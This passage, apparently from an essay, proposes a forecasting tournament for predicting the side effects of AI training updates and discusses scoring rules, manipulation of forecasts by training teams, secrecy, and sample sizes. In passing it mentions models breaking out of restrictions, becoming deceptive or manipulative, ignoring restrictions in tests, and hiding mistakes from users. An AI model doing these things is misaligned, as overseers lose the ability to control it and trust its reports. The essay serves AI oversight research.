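Some changes may be too dangerous to train even in isolation, such as one that might teach a very capable model to break out of its restrictions. The organiser should exclude these changes and publish how many were excluded, since the results would not apply to them.

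### When forecasters can affect the outcome

The proof that honest forecasts maximize a forecaster's expected score assumes that the forecast does not influence the event, which is false whenever a developer reacts to a warning. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption back to 1956.

Suppose an update has a 50% chance of causing trouble, and the developer adds safety training in proportion to the forecast, so that a forecast of p lowers the chance to 0.5 − p. A forecast of 25% is then self-consistent, because announcing it lowers the risk to 25%. But the expected Brier score is 0.5 − 2p + 3p², which is lowest at p = 1/3. A forecaster who wants the best score will therefore announce 33%, even though doing so lowers the risk to 17%.

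*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is a general problem. For yes-or-no questions, scoring rules can bring the highest-scoring answer as close as desired to a self-consistent one, provided the forecast's influence is limited. The paper proves that this is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes, so it is better to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each of five behaviours than to ask which will change most. A simpler solution is to keep the forecasts sealed until the tests are over, so that they have no influence. The organiser would need an exception for serious warnings, and in those cases the random draw would determine whether the original update is still trained.

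Members of the training team have more direct control over the outcome. A team that forecasts "no" can improve its score by making sure the answer is no. If it does this by fixing the data, everyone benefits, but the forecast didn't test foresight. It might also train the model on the test questions, which would hide the fault. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, confirms that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation and proposes a simple class of rules that discourages it in a setting with audits.

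The tournament can limit this by having the team submit its data and training recipe before forecasting and log any later changes, and by keeping most test prompts secret. The team's rewards for good forecasts should also be small compared with its rewards for a good model.

### Secrecy

Even the wording of a question can reveal what a company is working on. Outside forecasters could work on the developer's premises under confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors do. The organiser would at first publish only total scores and the number of updates, then release the questions about a year later.

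Readers must also be able to trust that the developer has not dropped embarrassing cases. Before training, the developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each question and each set of forecasts. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. It reveals nothing useful about a long file, but it no longer matches if anyone changes the file. The organiser keeps the complete list and can later check that no update is missing. OpenAI registered forecasts before a release for its simulation of GPT-5.4, so the practice is feasible. Developers of open models publish their data anyway, so they could run the first tournament with much less secrecy.

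### How many questions it would take

Results on a single question are very weak evidence of forecasting skill. In December 2011, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer to death, which settled a question in the intelligence contest about lethal clashes in nearby seas. Trained teams had an average Brier score of 0.72 on that question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone, although trained teams were clearly better overall.

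To compare two forecasters, the organiser takes the difference between their Brier scores on each question and averages it. Suppose the real average difference is d and the individual differences have a standard deviation of s. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions must be about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s ÷ d)²

If d is 0.02 and s is 0.15, then n = (2.8 × 7.5)² = 21², or about 440 questions. A difference of 0.02 is worth detecting because, if 20% of updates raise a behaviour, the base-rate rule scores 0.16, and an overseer who scored 0.14 would have a skill score of 0.125. Detecting a difference half as large would take about 1,760 questions. Chen and colleagues' formula beat the base rate by 0.039, which would take only about 116 questions to detect if s were the same.

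These numbers assume that the questions are independent, but questions about the same update are not, because data that makes a model more deceptive may also make it more manipulative. If each update has m questions, and the differences in score on any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the organiser needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many questions. With ten questions per update and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 3.7, so the tournament needs about 1,630 questions on 163 updates instead of 440 on 44.

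Asking more questions about each update helps less and less. With a correlation of 0.3, the tournament would still need about 132 updates (440 × 0.3) even if it asked unlimited questions about each one. Updates to the same model may also surprise forecasters in similar ways, so the organiser should spread the sample over several models. A developer that makes 100 updates a year could reach 163 in less than two years, and several developers together could reach it sooner.

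### Rare and severe side effects

A tournament can provide much less evidence about disasters. Suppose a developer makes 300 updates and none has a severe side effect. If the true rate per update were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so with 95% confidence the rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit after n updates is roughly 3/n. To bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, a developer would need 30,000 updates without a severe side effect, which would take 300 years at 100 updates a year. The evaluators would also have to recognise every severe side effect.

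Even those 300 clean updates would not show whether anyone could have foreseen a severe side effect. If no disaster happens, an overseer who always forecasts 0% gets a perfect score and beats a colleague who sensibly forecasts 0.5%. If disasters follow 1% of updates, the base-rate rule has a Brier score of 0.0099, so not even a perfect forecaster could beat it by 0.02. The logarithmic score would heavily penalise a forecast of 0% when the first disaster happened, but until then it would also favour whoever gave the lowest probability.

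The organiser can collect more evidence by asking about milder, more common events that might precede a disaster, such as a model ignoring a restriction in a test or hiding a mistake from a user. It can also train small isolated models on data likely to produce severe misbehaviour, mixed with harmless data that looks similar, and test whether overseers can tell the two kinds of data apart. Both approaches would provide enough positive cases for scoring. But they measure skill on easier or smaller problems, and Kahneman and Klein's work on fractionated expertise suggests that this skill may not carry over to forecasting disasters. An excellent record of forecasting sycophancy over 163 updates would not show that an overseer can foresee the one update in ten thousand that makes a model dangerous.
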